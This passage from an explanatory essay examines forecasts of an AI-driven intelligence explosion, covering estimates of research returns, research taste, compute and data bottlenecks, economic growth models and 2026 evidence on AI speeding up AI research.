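Their median for r is 1.2. They count software as doubling when an improvement is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. This definition fixes e at 1 and includes the value of better work in r. They start their estimate from computer vision, where training became 2^1.4 times as efficient each time the number of researchers doubled.

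| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to find ideas for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The conclusion depends on the value of capability, which enters in the second row. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as the extra capability from one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. If the extra capability were worth only one doubling of copies, r would be 0.6 and progress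 would slow down. The human studies are also limited, like all data on the most productive people, because they stop at the best human.

The range around the median is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, and leaves about a 40% chance that r is below 1. Yet the headline forecast is not very sensitive to r. Davidson and Houlden also estimate that software progress will immediately become 2 to 32 times faster when AI takes over the research, with a median of 8. They attribute half of past progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If software progress stayed at its new speed after the initial jump, the chance of three years' progress in one would be 60% and the chance of ten years' progress in one would be 17%, almost the same as their results.

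Acceleration matters more for the fastest scenarios. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months, and about a 10% chance that ten years would. If progress instead ran at a constant speed drawn from the same range, those chances would be about 20% and zero.

The initial jump may be too large, because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually, and their overall conclusions held. They are less certain how far software is from its limits. They guess, based partly on how inefficiently people learn, that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient. At the lower end of that range, an explosion would stop after roughly six years' worth of progress.

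### Whether better taste outruns harder ideas

AI Futures Project expects research taste, rather than the number of AI researchers, to drive the fastest takeoffs. Once AI does all the coding, speeding it up further adds little, because an AI company can run only so many experiments. With better taste, the company learns more from each one. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with the same chips. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

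If r is 1, with capability measured as effective compute, the condition e × r > 1 requires taste to grow by a larger percentage than effective compute does. Davidson and Houlden put the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. On *TasteVal*, Sherburn's test of how much computing power a model's choice of experiments saves, the best models' advantage used to double every 14 months, or grow 1.8-fold a year. That implies an e of about 0.26, far too low to meet the condition. Since December 2025 the advantage has doubled every three months, or grown 16-fold a year, which implies an e of about 1.2.

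The newer trend would be enough for a taste-only singularity if it continued. But it covers only a year, and effective compute may have grown more than tenfold then, which would lower the estimate. The test also uses fixed research problems, so it doesn't show whether models are improving equally fast at finding new questions.

In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, responded to preliminary results from a test of research taste by raising the estimate of the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. This change would raise the superintelligent AI researcher's taste from 51 to 64 times the median. Lifland also raised the estimated rate of improvement in AI taste by about a tenth.

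Another change in the update has the opposite effect, making takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions of the forecast left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit fully from a new training method, and the update includes it. One forecaster also allows for unforeseen delays. In a quarter of that forecaster's simulations, the step from automated coding to an AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything must take at least six months.

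With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version of the project's model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of full coding automation, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's personal estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

The update suggests a simple calculation of when the process starts. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles the speed of coding at AI companies. The gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and companies could do without human programmers when coding is 20 times as fast. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. All these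 dates assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows.

Takeoff doesn't have to depend on superhuman taste. Thomas Kwa of METR extends current trends in computing power and automation in a simpler model, with eight parameters instead of 33. In this model, AI would do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, research output increases by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Uncertainty about taste therefore matters more for how fast takeoff happens than for whether AI becomes extremely powerful.

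### The dispute over experiments

The main disagreement about all these forecasts is whether AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. A company with 900 times as much research labour and the same chips would have far more ideas than it had the computing power to test.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between research labour and computing power, so extra labour always helps, with diminishing returns. On their central settings, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of software progress by 2.8, and making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, for a combined speedup of 15 times. If the true elasticity is below one, the amount that extra labour can achieve is limited.

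One piece of evidence comes from researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others wrote about the arrival of superintelligence. They thought that with a tenth of the computing power, they would make progress 40% more slowly. This sounds like a mild bottleneck, but it doesn't reveal what happens with far more labour. Two formulas fit the answer equally well:

| Formula | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Research input with 900 times the labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
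|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute multiply, with exponents of 0.78 and 0.22 | 60% | about 200 times | No limit |
| Weighted harmonic mean, with a 7.4% weight on compute | 60% | 13 times | 13.5 times |

Both results in the table would be lower if it accounted for researchers duplicating each other's work. Asking people to imagine less compute tests the formula on one side of current conditions, but takeoff would happen on the other side. A company could learn more by giving one team many more AI agents but no extra chips, and measuring what the team discovers.

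People who expect a severe bottleneck argue that the experiments that matter most are nearly as large as the training runs for the best models. Davidson and Houlden agree that these experiments matter most, but point out that software improved rapidly even though the number of them a company could run didn't rise, because training runs grew along with companies' supply of chips. This is a good reply to the claim that progress needs a growing number of large experiments, but a weaker one to the claim that it needs larger experiments, since each experiment did get bigger. Davidson and Houlden lower r separately for that reason.

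Lifland adds that a company with an enormous amount of labour and few chips would switch to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. Past data might not reflect this, because nobody has yet had a reason to organise AI research that way.

Data could prove as scarce as chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments used much less computing power than leading models do, so the relative contributions may differ at full scale. AI Futures Project assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. If AI can write and select good training data itself, improving data is another research task. If new data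 has to come from people or from the physical world, it could be a weak link that faster thinking doesn't remove.

### The whole economy

In Jones and Tonetti's model of economic growth, automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. They run it under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across US private business, economic growth rises from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

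Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, rather than a literal forecast. Jones and Tonetti say that the two cases are extremes and that reality is likely to be a mixture of them.

Their version of the acceleration condition is a number they call Φ (phi). Growth explodes if it is above 1. It is approximately

Φ = [growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth in output

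The automation rate is the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. With people's productivity growing by 0.5% a year and output by 3%, the two cases are

private business: (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3 ≈ 1

computer industry: (0.5 + 4/0.7) / 3 ≈ 2

More exact values are 0.95 and 2.06. A lower σ, meaning tighter weak links, lowers Φ and makes an explosion less likely.

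The private-business case is just below the threshold. An automation rate slightly above 1.7% would pass it, but with Φ barely over 1, an explosion would be centuries away. Even with Φ at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years in the complete model, because people have to keep doing the remaining tasks until machines can take them over. A simplified calculation without the full set of weak links gives 23 years.

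### Fast research in a slow economy

A software intelligence explosion can happen while the economy grows at 2% a year. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so AI may be able to do all of that research long before it can rewire houses or care for patients. The condition e × r > 1 could then hold inside AI companies while the whole economy is still far from its own threshold.

Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent an explosion confined to software, because a single process in the model automates the production of both goods and ideas. The slow growth they find is therefore not evidence against such an explosion. But they also calculate what one might be worth. If AI became infinitely good at cognitive work that now earns a third of US income, and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 18% with σ at 0.3. If firms took ten years to put the new systems to use, that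 would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would be a historic boom but far short of explosive growth.

With σ at 0.75, the same change would make output more than three times as large, so the small result depends on weak links that constrain output tightly. It also depends on AI automating only cognitive work. If superhuman systems soon design cheap robots that can do most physical work, they remove the weak links and the economy moves towards the faster case. How long the two speeds can coexist depends on how long it takes to build those robots and the factories and power stations they need.

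### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

Anthropic reports that its engineers, who now work with AI assistance, shipped eight times as much code per quarter by mid-2026 as they did between 2021 and 2025. The value of that code rose less than eightfold, because programmers who can write code more easily also write more code of little value. In a July 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued that the eightfold rise still plausibly means that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

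METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it found that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

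A doubling of the overall pace of progress would imply a much larger effect on research. As Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, AI assistance doesn't supply more chips or data, and research has steep diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's figures give a sense of the size. If half of normal progress comes from software and AI explains 80% of the acceleration, AI has made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. On their central settings, that requires researchers who think roughly seven times as fast, or roughly 24 times as many researchers.

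That is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated earlier in 2026 that AI made AI research labour as a whole about 1.7 times as productive. Models have improved since then, and choosing better experiments could help more than adding labour. Something other than AI assistance could also have caused much of the speedup.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may have come from training methods that OpenAI benefited from earlier, rather than from AI assistance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its capability index accelerated by 90% in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025.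 This objection is serious because nobody credits AI assistance for the 2024 acceleration, when coding agents were still poor. It doesn't rule out a contribution from AI in 2026, though, and METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

A second kind of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do before it learns to act as an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI uses, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

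This break in the trend is weak evidence of a feedback loop. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research, using computing power it already had. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports part of this explanation, noting that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, even though it was far more useful. A long pause followed by a catch-up would make the later slope look steep.

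Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted that the sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in broader measures of capability. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

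None of this evidence directly tests whether e × r is above 1. A company that gets twice as much research done with AI has shown that e is greater than zero. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require progress to keep speeding up after adjusting for growth in computing power, since the supply of chips has grown throughout. A single doubling in speed followed by steady progress would be consistent with e × r below 1. Further doublings at ever shorter intervals would be much better evidence that it is above 1.

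Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is relevant but limited evidence, because a weak link may not become visible until other tasks have sped up enough.
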